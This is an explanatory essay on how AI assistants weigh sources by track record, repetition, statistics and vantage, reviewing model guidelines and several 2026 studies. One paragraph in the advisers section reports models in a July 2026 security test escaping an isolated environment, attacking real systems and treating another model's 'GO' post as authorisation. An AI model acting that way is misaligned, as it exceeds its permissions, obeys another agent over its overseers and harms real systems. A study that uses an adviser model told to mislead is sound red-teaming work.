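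For mixed cases, Loi recommends that the system judge the logic without regard to the source, judge the testimony with regard to it, and show the user which part got which treatment. Even then, the source still matters to the argument, because a writer chooses which facts to include. A reader who knows that the writer has an interest in the conclusion should look for omitted facts.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

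Both companies publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate situations. They accept that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, but they warn that training a model on a narrow rule can change its behaviour more broadly. For example, a model that learned to distrust columnists might start to dismiss anyone without credentials.

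In its constitution, Anthropic asks for scepticism toward unreliable websites. That is sensible advice about publishers, but it would not help much with the warehouse. A reputable newspaper might quote the spokesperson, who did not see the fire start, while the guard might post his account on an obscure, unreliable forum.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tells models to focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources" when answering factual questions (OpenAI, 2025). On topics with several perspectives, models should fairly describe significant views, "particularly those supported by reliable sources", and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. But a view's acceptance is a risky guide to its accuracy when forty articles repeat one man's account.

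OpenAI also ranks the people and texts that can give a model instructions, and web pages and quoted text have no authority by default. Whether to believe them is a separate question. A web page with no authority to instruct the assistant may still contain the best testimony about the fire.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec several times. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). That could matter when a user asks why the company let the explosion happen, though nobody has established that there was one. On 29 October, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of these values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as being truthful about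 what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

The release note for that revision, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces, lists new guidance on context, memory, personalization, human agency and oversight, but none on judging sources. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

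Neither Anthropic's advice about websites nor OpenAI's 2025 passages on reliable sources mentions whether a source had access to the events it describes. Both treat reliability as a property of the source alone, but whether a source was in a position to know also depends on the claim.

A developer could still use principles in the 2025 Spec to justify teaching assistants to consider what a source could have observed. OpenAI counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a lie of omission. An assistant that knew when the spokesperson arrived, and quoted her without mentioning it, would come close to such a lie. OpenAI also tells models to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and offers "If my sources are correct" as suitable wording. A user would learn more from being told that the only source arrived seven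 hours late than from that phrase.

### A rule that a developer could adopt

The objections narrow the rule without defeating it. A workable version might read:

When an answer depends on someone's report, an assistant should ask how that person could know the particular thing reported. It should give most weight to people who observed it or examined its traces or records, and count reports that come from the same observation as one. If a source had no way to know, its statement should not change the answer. If the assistant can't tell whether the source could know, it should look for what the source relied on, give the report limited weight and say that its basis is unknown. It should consider the source's honesty and interest separately, and judge arguments by their reasoning and the facts they depend on.

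Sometimes no source had access. Suppose the guard had been off sick and the investigator had not yet visited, so the assistant could find only the spokesperson and the column. It should not tell the user that accounts differ, because that would imply that somebody knows what happened. It also should not say there is no evidence of an explosion, because users may take that to mean there probably wasn't one.

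The assistant could say that it found no account from anyone who saw the fire start. It could add that the company says the fire came first but has not said how it knows, and that the alarm log or camera footage might settle the matter. If the user wants a best guess, the assistant can say how often such fires begin with an explosion and make clear that this is a general rate, not evidence about this warehouse. OpenAI ranks a hedged right answer above no answer, and no answer above a hedged wrong one, so a guess is worth giving only if the general rate is fairly informative.

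Developers will still have to make some choices that evidence about sources can't settle. One is how much to tell the user about what each source could have observed. Including a note on every source would make a two-line answer hard to read, so an assistant might do so only when sources conflict or when the answer rests on one of them. Another is how much weight to give a source whose access is unknown. A higher default weight lets in more rumours but excludes fewer witnesses who never said where they were.

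Developers must also decide how far users can change the rule. OpenAI lets users and developers override its default of an objective point of view. Someone who asks for a summary of what columnists think about the fire should get one, and the assistant can describe their opinions without treating them as evidence of what happened.

The stakes matter too. A historian can set aside an unsupported rumour that more drums in the warehouse may explode, but a family living across the road may want to leave before anyone finds out whether it is true. An assistant that discounts the rumour should still tell the family about it.

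## Controlled tests of how models treat sources

A developer who wants an assistant to follow this rule needs to know how models already treat sources. Real news stories make poor tests because a model may have learned the outcome in training, and because a newspaper differs from a blog in dozens of ways, any of which could explain why a model prefers it. Experimenters therefore invent scenarios and compare matched pairs, two versions of a case that differ in only one feature. If a model's answer changes between versions, that feature is probably the reason.

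### Naming the better source and following it

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published results for 13 models on their 500 invented scenarios. One scenario asks whether a reference binder is in the upper or lower cabinet at 2 p.m. A trusted record gives its location at 10 a.m., and two observers give conflicting reports of where it was at noon.

The scenario also gives each observer's track record on eight earlier reports that somebody checked. One observer was right seven times and the other four times, which is no better than guessing between two cabinets. The experimenters swap the two records, leave everything else alone and measure how the model's choices change:

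**swap effect = share of B answers when B's observer has the better record − share of B answers when A's observer has it**

A model that always sides with the observer who has the better record scores 100 percentage points, and a model that ignores the records scores 0. The experimenters also ask the model which observer was right more often, in a separate conversation where it can't see its other answer.

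| Model | Named the better source | Swap effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |

In the 300 most closely matched scenarios, Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can download, almost always identified the more accurate observer, but its choices did not change when the records were swapped. GPT-6 Sol also identified the more accurate observer, and it changed its choice every time the records were swapped.

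When Zhang and colleagues looked only at scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had correctly named the better source in both versions, its swap effect stayed at 0.7 points. A failure to notice the records therefore doesn't explain the low scores.

Zhang and colleagues don't mark either cabinet as the correct answer. An observer who is right seven times in eight on a two-way question has a likelihood ratio of about 7, and one who is right half the time has a ratio of 1. A model should therefore side with the observer who has the better track record unless other evidence outweighs it. The trusted record from ten o'clock might outweigh it if the model assumes that binders seldom move, but that justification is weaker across 300 scenarios that also cover schedules, permissions and quantities.

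Naming the better source is also easier than it sounds, since Qwen3.8-27B can evidently pick the higher of two unequal records without reliably knowing either. When both observers had been right seven times, it recognised the tie in only 0.3% of cases, and when both had been right four times, in 3%. GPT-6 Sol recognised 99% of the ties. In a further test, Qwen3.8-27B recovered both exact scores 36% of the time.

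The gap between recognising something and using it also appears in problems with a checkable answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested what 12 models do with an answer from another source. In their example, a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when it is 127. They measured separately whether a model could solve a problem, whether it could judge a proposed answer, and whether it adopted that answer when solving the problem. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a wrong answer in the checking task still adopted it 93 to 100% of the time. Correct rejection made the most difference to adoption on problems where checking the answer took the least work.

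A developer can't find out whether an assistant takes a source's vantage into account by asking it about vantage. The assistant might correctly explain that a spokesperson who arrived at nine, hours after a fire started at 2:10, could not have seen it start, and still give the same answer about the fire as it would if she had been there.

### Copies and separate observations

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models count observations or only messages. They built up the reports in four steps. First, one messenger passes on an observer's record. Then the same messenger repeats it. Next, a second messenger passes on the same record. Finally, the second messenger passes on a different observer's record instead. In the warehouse case, the last step would be like going from two newspapers that both quote the guard to one that quotes the guard and one that quotes the investigator.

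| Model | Same messenger repeats the record | Second messenger passes on the same record | Second messenger passes on a separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |

Each number is the change in the model's choices, in percentage points, from the step before. Because the messengers never make mistakes, only the separate observation should matter. GPT-5.4 came close to this pattern. When one messenger repeated himself, Claude Opus 4.7 changed its choices by 17.3 points, and GPT-6 Sol moved 23 points in the opposite direction, which is also hard to justify.

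GPT-5.4 almost ignored track records but responded more strongly than any other model to a separate observation. GPT-6 Sol followed track records perfectly but responded less to a separate observation. In a test that arranged the same elements differently, its response to whether reports came from separate observations fell to 0.7 points. Models therefore don't have one general skill with sources that a single test could measure.

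Some models also responded to things that carry no information. Changing only the order of the paragraphs moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 0.2. An assistant using a model like Qwen3.5-27B could therefore give two users different accounts of the same fire if the search engine returned the same results in a different order.

### What a written rule changed

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a developer could fix this in three of the Qwen models by telling the model what to do. They added text containing no new evidence just before the final question and measured the swap effect again on all 500 scenarios.

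| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The facts about each source, restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, set out as a ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The ledger and a weighting rule | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the current evidence, whether the reports were independent, and when the events happened. The model was also not to count repeated reports from one piece of evidence as independent support, or to decide the answer from the order of the text alone. The rule increased the swap effect by 39.2 points in one model and 47.2 in the other. Organising the facts as a ledger made little difference.

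The results were less consistent outside these two models and this measure. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B's response to track records never exceeded 0.6 points, though the rule raised its response to separate observations from 36.2 to 58.2. The rule also reduced the effect of event timing in Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points. All three models still answered every question correctly when a trusted record settled it.

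Two of the models could therefore make much more use of track records without further training. But the experimenters had already extracted every relevant fact about every source and placed it next to the question. An assistant that has just read ten search results about the warehouse would have to compile that list itself, and most of the articles would not contain those facts.

Every original source in these scenarios could observe what it reported, so the rule doesn't mention whether a source was able to. The closest feature is evidence quality, which the experimenters lowered by hiding part of a label, such as the end of the binder's tag in a photograph. This moved choices by 0.8 to 15.1 points, depending on the model. Small effects could be reasonable, since a partly hidden tag may still be good evidence that it is the right binder. With the ledger and the rule, the effect rose from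 2.8 to 16.0 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 2.0 to 14.0 in Qwen3.6-27B.

### Impossible numbers from a plausible analyst

A source can also offer evidence of its own reliability by describing a method and quoting statistics. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models check such evidence. In one scenario, four people in a workplace chat estimate what share of customers a company keeps. One gives a figure far from the others', and the experimenters vary how that person supports it. The variations include no support, a sensible method with valid statistics, the same method with impossible statistics, and technical jargon from the wrong field.

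The impossible statistic in the customer scenario is a 95% confidence interval (the range of values consistent with the sample) only 0.06 percentage points wide. For a survey of 2,400 customers in which 75% stayed, the correct width is about 2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or 3.5 points, which is nearly sixty times the claimed width.

To measure how much a model relied on this source, Pradhan and Goley calculated a source preference index:

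**(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (the source's figure − average of the other sources)**

The index is 0 if the model matches the others' average and 1 if it adopts the source's figure. In one case the others averaged about 82% and the source, an analyst, said 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said the analyst's interval was suspiciously tight, then estimated 52 to 55%. An estimate of 55% gives (55 − 82) / (49 − 82), or 0.82, so the model moved about four-fifths of the way to the analyst's figure despite doubting the interval.

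When given the claim alone and asked to review its statistics, all six models in the study identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the group chat, however, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the source an average index of 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. Across models and scenarios, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Sonnet 4.5's reasoning questioned the interval in 29% of customer cases, but the model still endorsed the source in about half of those.

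Models missed some of the flaws even in isolation. In a marketing scenario, the source reported a p-value (a measure of how surprising a result would be by chance) lower than the test could produce, and no model spotted this more than 23% of the time. The instructions also changed along with the number of sources, since models were told to review statistics in the isolated task but to give an estimate in the group task.

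Pradhan and Goley therefore added instructions to the group task. Advice to think carefully about all the sources had almost no effect. They then tried a checklist of the exact checks to perform, which a developer could write only by knowing the errors in advance.

| Model | Impossible statistics: before → after the checklist | Valid statistics: before → after the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
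| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |

They conclude that the checklist caused blanket scepticism, because every model that trusted the impossible statistics substantially less also trusted the valid ones less. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 fit that description. But the table is a little more encouraging than this conclusion, since the difference in trust between valid and impossible statistics grew in all six models. In GPT-5.4 it grew from 0.10 to 0.28, with hardly any loss of trust in the valid ones. A warning about sources that were not there, like the spokesperson, could make an assistant also doubt sources that were, like the guard. A test of any such warning has to include well-placed witnesses to detect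 this effect.

Pradhan and Goley also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activity, on two open models. They trained the probes on one subject and tested them on another, scoring each from 0.5, which is chance, to 1. A probe for whether the source had described an appropriate method scored 0.83 in Qwen 32B and 0.92 in OLMo 3.1. A probe for whether the statistics were possible scored only 0.52 and 0.56. But when the models were given the claim alone, probes separated possible from impossible statistics fairly well, scoring 0.87 and 0.88 on average.

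That suggests the models did not carry a usable signal about the bad numbers into the group task, or at least not one the probes could detect. After a model's initial training on text, developers post-train it by rewarding answers that people or other models prefer. Pradhan and Goley found that post-training made the models they examined rely more on an analytical style but did not teach them to check numbers.

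One experiment, though designed for another purpose, bears directly on vantage because a description of a method answers the question "How do you know that?" When the source gave only a bare claim, models picked it as the most credible of the four 7 to 36% of the time. When it described a plausible method without statistics, they picked it 62 to 98% of the time. Jargon from the wrong field helped much less in most models. So models respond when a source explains the basis of its claim. But the explanation also made the message longer and more technical, and the models couldn't tell whether the source had done the work.

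### Institutions, individuals and repetition

The sources in these tests were mostly anonymous observers or colleagues. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, asked what difference the type of source makes. They showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the birth date of a fictional person, and had the model choose. They ran each conflict without naming any sources and then again with a source on each table:

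**source preference = probability of answer A with sources named − probability of answer A with no sources named**

The people and places were invented, so the models could not rely on facts from training. The experimenters also showed each pair in both orders. Models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 ranked both agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media accounts, and all 13 preferred a table with any named source to one marked as having no source. The models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

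The preferences for higher circulation and more followers probably reflect deference to prestige, but the preference for government is harder to interpret. The invented agencies suited the subject, so a conflict about a person might set a civil registry, which has birth records, against a stranger on social media, who may have nothing. A model that considered what each source could have observed would choose the registry, and so would a model that simply defers to institutions. Separating the two would require cases where the institution is badly placed to know, such as a warehouse company's press office describing what happened seven hours before anyone from the office arrived.

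Schuster and colleagues compared a newspaper from the same place as the person or event with one from elsewhere, a difference more closely related to what a source could have observed. Most models slightly preferred the local paper. A local paper is more likely to have had a reporter nearby, but its name also shares a word with the table, and a model might respond to the shared word.

Repetition easily overturned the models' ranking of sources. The experimenters set a government agency's claim against one from social media and varied how the social media claim appeared.

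| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift from the original preference |
|---|---|
| In two identical tables, from two accounts | 33.9 |
| In one table that named both accounts | 6.2 |
| In two identical tables, from the same account | 30.0 |

The models mostly ignored a second account when its name appeared beside the first, even though it could be a second witness and so might deserve some weight. But they switched sides when they saw the same account's table printed twice, which should have carried no extra weight.

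Telling models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition strengthened their original preferences, but usually not enough to restore them. Fine-tuning one small model worked better. Neither table gave the models grounds to decide, yet most picked an answer even when they could choose "Can't be answered". An assistant with the same habit would side with a spokesperson or a columnist even when neither knew anything about the matter.

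These were mostly small or mid-sized models that answered with one letter and no reasoning. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a repeated message shifted GPT-5.4 by only 2.7 points. This suggests that newer models can resist repetition better, although the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

Again, what models said about sources did not always match what they did. Schuster and colleagues asked each of the 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, with no conflict to resolve, for 15 kinds of comparison. In 139 of the 195 results, the model stated the same preference it had shown in its choices, but more strongly. In 38, it stated a significant preference for one source after showing a significant preference for the other in its choices.

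### A language that marks how the speaker knows

English speakers can leave out how they know something, but Turkish verbs make it harder to omit. The past-tense ending *-DI* usually suggests that the speaker witnessed an event, while *-mIş* usually suggests that the speaker heard about it or inferred it. *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü* means "Ahmet saw Ali", and *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş* means roughly "Ahmet apparently saw Ali". Linguists disagree about whether *-DI* itself expresses witnessing or is an ordinary past tense that listeners often take to imply it.

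The endings look ideal for testing vantage, but Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, used them to test the effect of a source's trustworthiness. They asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ..." In both cases the speaker was passing on someone else's word, and only the trustworthiness of the source changed.

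| Source in the sentence | Completions with *-DI* | Completions with *-mIş* | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy, such as an official alert | 48.5% | 23.1% | 28.4% |
| Less trustworthy, such as a neighbour | 36.5% | 33.9% | 29.5% |

Turkish speakers use the "witnessed" verb ending more often for secondhand news when they trust the person who told them. The ending reflects how firmly they commit to a claim as well as how they learned it. A model trained to infer from wording what a speaker observed could therefore make mistakes, since a verb that expresses confidence may only mean that the speaker trusts the source.

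The experimenters then tested ten language models on 200 sentences, in three formats. The pattern was weak and unstable. When the models filled the gap freely, Gemma 3 27B shifted in the human direction, using *-DI* in 98.5% of its usable answers for trusted sources and 88.9% for less trusted ones. Orbita shifted the other way, with 67.5% for trusted sources and 81.5% for less trusted ones. Several models rarely produced a usable ending. When the models had to choose between two complete words, most moved slightly in the human direction, but no model's shift was statistically reliable after a correction for testing ten models.

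These were open models, several of them small, so the result is only weak evidence about the strongest ones. Like the civil registry example, the sentences also mix trust in a source with the source's access to the facts. A municipality that shuts off the water knows that it did so, but the lady next door may know more about whether water is reaching the building, because she can turn on a tap. Karakaş and Şimşek did not vary whether the speaker had witnessed the event, which is the distinction the endings are best known for marking.

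### When counting once makes answers worse

As set out earlier, a developer could adopt a rule that counts reports from the same observation as one. This is right for copies, but a study from November 2026 shows how it can go wrong when the reports are not quite copies. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. They varied how much the three reports from one source shared their errors.

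The reports can share no errors, like those of three guards from one security firm who stood at different gates; some errors, like those of three newspapers that each interviewed the same guard; or all errors, like three copies of one article. The prompt stated all the probabilities, so every case had an exact correct answer.

Without special instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave that answer to within 0.001 in all but three of their combined 5,952 cases. The experimenters then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source and count it once. Both models followed this instruction perfectly, and in cases where the reports were independent, their average squared error rose from almost zero to 0.044, equivalent to being wrong by about 21 percentage points.

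Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports at every level of overlap. This makes an instruction to discard reports tempting, though it could help or harm the model.

| Overlap in the errors of one source's reports | What three agreeing reports are worth | What Haiku 5.5 counted them as | Effect of the instruction on Haiku's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 reports | 3.9 | 0.030 worse |
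| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.007 worse |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.010 better |
| Complete | 1 | 2.9 | 0.030 better |

A fourth model, GPT-6 Luna, matched the answer the instruction called for in only 165 of 744 cases with no overlap, yet its error fell by 0.014. Its original answers had stayed too close to the starting probability, and the instruction moved some of them in the right direction. How often a model follows an instruction is therefore a poor measure of whether the instruction helps.

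Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note. It told the model that copies add no evidence, that other reports from one source add an amount that depends on how they arose, and that it should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. This note did almost no harm to any of the four models. A developer could write a similar rule, saying that copied articles add no evidence and that separate interviews with the same witness add a little.

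The models got near-perfect scores only when they were told the exact amount of overlap. In an exploratory test, the experimenters described the overlap only in words. Opus 5.5 then came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in 319 of 998 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. The models could hardly have done so in every case without the exact figures, and no assistant reading about a real fire will have them. But the results suggest that the strongest models can do the arithmetic, so the harder problem is working out where each report came from.

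### A forecast that adds no observation

Commentary adds no new observations, and one experiment comes close to testing how models treat it. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models a series of 16 readings, or a written summary of such a series, and asked whether the next value would be high or low. In some cases they added a forecast from an outside tool and told the models that the tool had analysed the same observations. They made this forecast wrong every time.

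The forecast reduced accuracy more than any other conflict tested. When it came after the observations in the prompt, the Qwen3 and Gemma models often got almost every case wrong, though they were nearly perfect with the observations alone. The Llama and Mistral models were less affected. The equivalent mistake in the warehouse case would be to read the guard's statement and then believe a columnist who drew the opposite conclusion from it.

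The comparison isn't exact, because a forecasting tool may be better than a language model at extending a trend, so a model that had never seen the tool fail had some reason to follow it. The forecast also answered the question directly, while getting an answer from the observations took a further step. Even so, models that rely on a conclusion more than on the evidence behind it would give a columnist too much weight.

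Carletti and colleagues also marked some evidence as unreliable, by deleting half the readings or noting that the observations behind a summary were incomplete or corrupted. These marks affected most models less than the recency of the evidence did. The note about incomplete observations in effect meant that the source could not see everything. But it came with a warning that the evidence was poor, so the models did not have to infer why the source might be wrong.

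### Which features these tests vary

| Test | What the experimenters varied | Closest approach to vantage |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Track record, evidence quality, independence, timing, paragraph order | Half-readable labels on what the observer recorded |
| Pradhan and Goley | Method, statistics, agreement with others | Whether the source explains how it knows |
| Schuster and colleagues | Type of source, popularity, repetition | Local against distant newspapers |
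| Karakaş and Şimşek | Trustworthiness of a secondhand source | Verb endings that mark the speaker's access, which stays the same |
| Shao and colleagues | Overlap between reports | None; every source has the same reliability |
| Carletti and colleagues | Recency, missing data, an added forecast | A forecast with no observation of its own |

None of these tests varies only the source's chance to observe. A test that did so would keep the guard, his words, his record, his employer and his confidence the same, and change only whether he was at the gate or at home when the fire started.

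The existing results don't predict how a model would do on this test. GPT-6 Sol's perfect response to track records is weak evidence that it would do well, because GPT-5.4 had almost no response to track records but the strongest response to separate observations. A track record is also given as a score that a model can compare with another score. The spokesperson's arrival at nine has no score, so the model has to notice the time, compare it with 2:10 and work out that she could not have seen which came first.

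## Tests with advertisements, advisers, websites and news

The invented scenarios put every relevant fact about a source next to its claim. On the web, a claim may come halfway through a long video, with no mention of who paid for it. Some researchers have therefore tested models on real advertisements, scams, websites and news articles. This gives them less control, but the material is closer to what an assistant reads.

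### Paid recommendations

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models first in a simple game and later on real advertising. In the game, two copies of a model looked at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimated the difference between the two colours. Player 1 had an easier picture with the same answer. Player 2 then saw either the advice Player 1 had sent or the answer Player 1 had given privately. Both models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moved further towards the private answer than towards the advice, as people do. This makes sense because a rival may send bad advice but has no reason to give a wrong answer of its own.

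In the next experiment, models judged recommendations that Oktar and colleagues had earlier shown to people. Both the speaker's closeness to the listener and the reward varied. In separate conversations, each model rated how trustworthy the speaker was, how attractive the incentive was, and how good the recommended option seemed. Wu and colleagues put the first two ratings into the rational model of vigilance and checked how closely its predictions correlated with the third. A high correlation means that a model used its own views about trust and incentives consistently, even if those views were wrong.

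GPT-4o scored 0.91. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer did worse; o1 scored 0.71 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received one, which is an assistant's usual position.

Wu and colleagues then randomly sampled 300 sponsored segments from YouTube. They removed the brand names so that models could not use what they already knew about a product, and asked for the same three ratings. Agreement with the rational model almost disappeared.

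| Model | Invented recommendations | Sponsored videos | Sponsored videos, with a reminder about motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Each figure averages the correlations from several ways of asking. The one-sentence reminder told the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to the channel's intentions and incentives. It raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and question format, and the increase was statistically significant in eight of them. The highest correlation was still only 0.31.

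Length seems to be part of the problem. Even with the reminder, GPT-4o's direct answers correlated with the rational model at 0.39 on the shortest quarter of the transcripts and at zero on the longest quarter. A model that discounts the warehouse spokesperson's denial when it is presented in one sentence might therefore not discount it in the middle of a long press release.

The fall in correlation from about 0.9 to about 0.1 probably exaggerates the difference, though. Every speaker in the videos was a paid stranger, so trust and incentives varied less than in the invented cases, and that alone would lower the correlation. Wu and colleagues add that the models may have considered how much the presenter knew about the product, which the rational model leaves out. All three models in the table also date from 2024, which makes them old by December 2026.

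### Advisers who mislead

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5, on 24 tasks built mostly from real material. The models looked for a safe download among websites that carried viruses, picked the best of four listings while avoiding a scam that had appeared on an online marketplace, or chose which of four code changes would fix a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, advised them. It knew the right choice and had secret instructions either to help or to mislead.

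Without advice, the models solved between 67% and 74% of the tasks on average. Bad advice lowered this by 41 percentage points and good advice raised it by 20.

Robinson and colleagues tested whether the models followed bad advice because they could not recognise it. They had the models rate the recommended action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The average rating was −0.47 when the adviser misled them and 0.54 when it helped. The models could usually tell good advice from bad but often didn't act on that judgement, much like the models that named the better observer and then ignored the records.

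They tried two remedies. The first warned the model that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and told it to follow the advice only if it believed the advice was correct. The second, which they call a vigilance harness, keeps the adviser's words away from the decision. In separate conversations, a model works out which action the adviser wants, rates that action without seeing the advice, and chooses an action of its own. A program then compares two weights, the model's estimated success rate without help and its trust in the adviser, which rises or falls with each rating.

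| | Misleading adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | −41 | +20 |
| Warning | −23 | +4 |
| Harness | −4 | +3 |

These are average percentage-point changes in the share of tasks solved, compared with having no adviser. Robinson and colleagues write that the harness largely keeps the benefits of good advice, but on these averages it loses most of them, leaving models performing about as well as they would without an adviser.

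The arithmetic suggests why. If trust starts at 0.5 and the model gives the recommended action a positive rating v, the harness's formulas give this result after one step:

**trust = 0.5 + 0.25 × v²**

Good advice gets an average rating of 0.54, which raises trust only to 0.57. If a model solves 70% of tasks alone, its own choice has a weight of 0.7, so the program would side with the adviser only if the advice was rated above 0.89. The shopping and coding tasks involve a single decision, so a good adviser has no time to earn more trust.

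During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment and attacked real systems, communicating through a makeshift message board. According to Robinson and colleagues, one model had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm, but when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated the post as authorisation and ran the code. It apparently did not consider whether the other model could authorise anything.

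The adviser in the experiment always knew the right answer, so only its honesty varied. The warehouse columnist, by contrast, may sincerely believe what he writes about the explosion but has no way of knowing whether it is true. A warning about manipulation would not help an assistant notice that he couldn't know.

### What news websites do to a model's answer

An assistant that searches the web has to decide how much to change its beliefs based on what it finds. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, using 13 models, 132 news websites and nearly 670,000 trials.

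Every question had a number as its answer, such as a country's ratio of teachers to pupils in a particular year. The model first gave its own answer, the prior. The experimenters then told it that a named website gave a certain figure, the claim, and asked the question again to get a new answer, the posterior. They made each claim by multiplying the true answer by a third, a half, one, two or three. For example, if the true answer is 20, the claim might be 40. If the model's prior is 30 and its posterior is 36, it has changed its answer by 6.

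The websites had scores for reliability that combined several well-known sets of ratings. Ashkinaze and colleagues chose equal numbers of more and less reliable sites at three levels of popularity, so that they could separate the two effects. Their main measure is:

**source discernment = rank correlation between the size of the change and the website's reliability**

One measure would be 1 if a model always changed its answer most for the most reliable sites, and 0 if reliability made no difference. Another, truth discernment, is high if a model changes its answer more when the claim is closer to the truth than the model's prior was.

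| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer when shown a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

No model scored above 0.06 for source discernment. Across all 13 models, the size of the change correlated with popularity at 0.07 and with reliability at 0.03. Both effects were tiny, but popularity's was about twice as large.

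Newer and larger models were generally better at judging claims but not sources. GPT-5 had much higher truth discernment than GPT-4o but lower source discernment. In two of the four pairs of larger and smaller models, the larger model had higher source discernment, by less than 0.03 each time. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that a model can reason about whether a number is plausible, but judging a website takes specific knowledge that the model may not have learned in training.

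The correlation may be low partly because the answers have different units, so the size of a change depends heavily on the question. A second measure avoids this by comparing changes on the same question and counting how often the more reliable site produced the larger one. The models scored 51% or 52%, where chance is 50%. But they didn't change their answers in nearly half of the trials, and a tie counts as half a success, which pulls the score towards 50%.

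It is also debatable how much weight a model should give to a news site's general reliability here. No newspaper counted the teachers in Haiti in 1984, so any site that printed the figure was repeating someone else's count, and a model that considered vantage would check whose it was. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that reliability can depend on the claim. For example, a drug-information site is more credible about drugs than about films. They say that nobody has such scores for large numbers of sites. Even so, a careful site makes fewer mistakes when it copies a figure, and vantage gives no reason for a popular site to have more influence than a reliable one.

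### Telling models to consider the website

The experimenters tried four instructions, each intended to fix a different failure.

| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1, then change the answer accordingly | Source discernment rose to 0.089 |
| Treat the claim as evidence in a Bayesian calculation, weighted by reliability | Source discernment rose, but models changed their answers too much and truth discernment fell |
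| Decide whether the original answer was correct before changing it | Models kept more of their correct answers |
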